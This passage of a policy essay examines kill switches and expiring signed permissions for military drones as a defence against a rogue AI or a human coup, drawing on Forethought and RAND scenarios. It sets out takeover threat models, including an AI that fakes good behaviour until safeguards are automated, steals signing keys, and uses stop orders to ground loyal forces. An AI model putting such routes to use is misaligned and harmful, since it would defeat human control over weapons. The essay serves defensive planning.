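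The same Forethought paper also recommends dividing command so that no single person can control enough military AI systems to stage a coup. Orders could pass through several officials in the normal hierarchy or require joint approval from senior officials, possibly with a veto for judges. For the fleet of 10,000, the army could set up ten commands, each with its own signing key for 1,000 drones. An AI that obtained three keys could keep 3,000 drones working, but the other 7,000 would stop within 24 hours of their last genuine renewal.

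This helps only if the ten commands don't all depend on the same software. In an invented scenario from Forethought, most military personnel use the same AI adviser because it is better than its rivals. A group of officers hacks it, and it tells everyone at once that a coup has broad military support and has already succeeded. The other officers still have their own keys and troops, but they don't resist because they think they are alone. Real officers might telephone each other, but the scenario is a good reason to give them a way to talk that bypasses the main network.

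### Using the switch against loyal forces

A kill switch can also help the AI. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a president hacks into many military AI systems at once, disables some and uses the rest to impose martial law. An AI with the signing keys could disable the weapons it chose through their kill switches, without hacking them.

Suppose the AI has taken over the onboard computers of 1,000 of the 10,000 drones, and people still control the other 9,000. If the AI also has the key for stop orders, it can use the stop mechanism to ground those 9,000, while its own 1,000 ignore any orders that people send. The AI would then control the only drones still able to fly, despite having started with a tenth of the fleet.

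A forged stop order that grounds 9,000 drones during an uprising could decide the outcome. This weakens the earlier argument that one signature out of five is enough because a forged stop order would only waste a mission. The army could make the number of signatures depend on how many drones an order covers, so that one officer could stop a single drone but stopping the whole fleet would need four or five signatures. It could also limit each stop key to one unit. If each key worked on only 100 drones, the AI would need 90 keys to ground all 9,000.

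Expiring permissions can be misused in a similar way, though more slowly. An AI that controlled only the links could drop the renewals meant for loyal units, and half of their drones would stop within 12 hours. Crews who could renew permissions by cable would not have this problem.

A stopped drone that lands and waits for its crew to restart it is lost for a few hours, while one that destroys itself is lost for good. General Power objected to a destruct command on nuclear missiles because an enemy might use it to disarm the force, and his objection applies much more to drones that destroy themselves than to those that land. For drones that can land safely, the best stop is probably one that the crew can reverse by hand but nobody can reverse by radio. A loitering munition in flight usually cannot land and be used again, so self-destruction may be the only way to stop it.

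### Would the AI wait until people had automated the safeguards?

An AI that planned ahead might behave well while people held the keys and serviced the drones, then defect once machines had taken over both jobs. Christiano and Karnofsky both describe defections that follow a long period of good behavior. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* warns that as AI replaces people in government, nobody will be left to refuse unlawful orders or carry them out slowly. Automation could also replace the officer who declines to sign a renewal.

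The risk that an AI will be replaced while it waits is a weak safeguard. Developers replace their models often, and a successor might not share the AI's aims, but it also might. A better safeguard is that people decide which steps to automate, and some of the most important ones take little work to keep manual. If each renewal took half a minute, 10,000 a day would take about 83 hours of work, or roughly 11 people on eight-hour shifts, which an army with 10,000 drones can staff.

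Keeping ground crews would cost far more, and automating their work would save money. This safeguard will therefore probably erode first, without anyone deciding to give it up. An army could at least track the loss by calculating each year how long its drones could keep flying if all its people stopped work. If that time rose from 40 minutes to four days, commanders would know they had to rely more on permissions and timers.

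Drills would also help. The army could withhold renewals from 500 drones for a day and count how many kept operating. If none did, it could be 95 percent confident that the check failed on fewer than 0.6 percent of the fleet. But a patient AI would not interfere with the drill, so a good result would show only that the equipment worked that day. The result would apply to a later defection only if the AI could not alter the circuit in the meantime.

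### Would it build its own weapons?

None of these mechanisms would apply to weapons that an AI built for itself. Forethought notes that raising an army today takes many people and a long time, so it is almost impossible to do in secret. It expects this to change if AI can automate the design and manufacture of weapons. In its example, the government tries to break up an AI company, and the head of the company then orders a robot workforce to make an army of tiny drones.

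If the AI started building replacement drones only after it defected, people would have some time to respond. A captured factory that made 200 drones a day would need 50 days to replace the 10,000 whose permissions had lapsed. During that time, the army could attack the factory or cut off its electricity, unless the AI had already used the kill switches to disarm the army.

Kill switches would do much less against a secret build-up that was complete before anyone suspected it. For that case, Forethought proposes substantial government oversight of weapons development once AI makes it much more powerful. Inspectors would have trouble finding small drones by tracking their electronics, since the Russian drones that struck Zaporizhzhia ran on an ordinary commercial computer. Explosives are probably easier to trace. Kill switches cannot contain an AI with its own arms industry, but no AI system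 is known to have one, and locking the existing arsenal would still deny an AI the quickest route to a large force.

### Would people notice in time?

A permission-based design stops the drones only after people stop renewing their permissions, and people would have no reason to do that until they realized something was wrong. If that took a week, the defection could last up to eight days with 24-hour permissions and up to 14 with seven-day permissions. If it took one day, 24-hour permissions would limit the defection to two days, so faster detection can matter more than shorter permissions.

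The best available evidence on how officials might react comes from exercises at RAND, an American policy research organization. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises in which a total of about 50 people, including current and former officials and analysts, played the president's senior national security advisers. In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents had spread around the world without human control and were taking over factories.

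The players wanted to prepare for war around Taiwan if China had attacked, but to work closely with China to contain a rogue AI if one was responsible. They could not easily do both, so a wrong guess would have been damaging. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centers that the attacker might have compromised and preparing to neutralize dangerous drones and robots. Withholding permissions from weapons that are behaving strangely would be another such step, since officers can do it before they know the cause.

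In all four exercises, the players wanted to shut down robots and other machines that might be infected, but they thought the government was poorly equipped to do so. The government would need help from the manufacturers, some of them abroad. Some players thought the shutdown switches would have to be physically built into the machines, because a compromised machine might not obey a command. Others worried that putting such switches in many networked products could create security and civil rights problems. Players in one exercise pointed out that a rogue AI would probably have compromised ordinary communications too, so the government would need a separate, trusted way to communicate.

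These are opinions, and no one tested any equipment. In the scenario, the AI agents had also already spread everywhere, which would make almost anyone pessimistic. Still, the players included former senior government officials, and they did not know of a plan for identifying compromised machines and shutting them down. An army could write such a plan for its own drones much more easily than a government could for every robot in the country.

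The incidents at OpenAI and AISI also give little reason to expect people to notice quickly.

### If the switches did not work

People might then turn to much cruder measures. In another RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines three that the United States could in theory use alone and at short notice against an AI that had spread around the world. He finds none of them reliable.

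One option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, which produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering the continental United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 explosions. Buildings would shield many of the computers inside them, and the only way to learn the full effect would be to try it. The pulse could also wreck the power grid and communications that people would need to fight back, while robots with good shielding might survive. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of an attack on them.

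Another option is to shut down the internet. This would disrupt essential services everywhere and would probably be incomplete, because the internet has many duplicate routes across many countries. The last option is to release specialized AI programs to hunt the rogue one. Vermeer considers this more targeted but speculative, because the programs might fail and people might lose control of them too.

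Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data center or dividing a network into isolated parts. Those seem more useful against an AI that controls a single military command network, since the army knows where most of its computers are. They would not stop drones that could choose targets without the network, so those drones need a stop mechanism on board. His main conclusions are that people should plan before a crisis and that preventing one matters most.

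### Would armies accept weapons that a jammer can turn off?

Most small drones can be built to stop when their permission isn't renewed and still work under jamming, because the renewals don't have to come by radio. A crew member can load a permission by cable when changing the battery or before launching a loitering munition. If the permission lasts two hours and the drone can fly for 40 minutes, the drone will land or hit something before the permission expires, so it doesn't need a renewal during the flight.

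The crew's device would need its own supply of permissions, which a headquarters could issue once a day over a protected line or by courier. An enemy that captured the device could use only the permissions left from that day. The crew would also have to be present at every launch. Some armies want to avoid this, but most launches today already require someone to be there.

Reliability would be a more serious complaint. Soldiers would look for ways around a check that often failed, much as Strategic Air Command apparently got around its Minuteman locks. But the armed forces came to accept nuclear locks once they saw a practical benefit, and permissions might have a practical benefit for drone units too, because an enemy who captured a crate of drones could use them only until their permissions expired.

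The objection is much stronger for weapons that spend days or weeks away from people. A submarine that can operate for 60 days cannot get a new permission by cable, and radio may not reach it underwater. Its owners would have to give it a permission that lasts the whole patrol, bring it to the surface regularly to renew the permission, or accept that it might stop working at sea. If they gave it a 60-day permission and its onboard computer began working against them on the second day, the submarine could remain dangerous for another 58 days.
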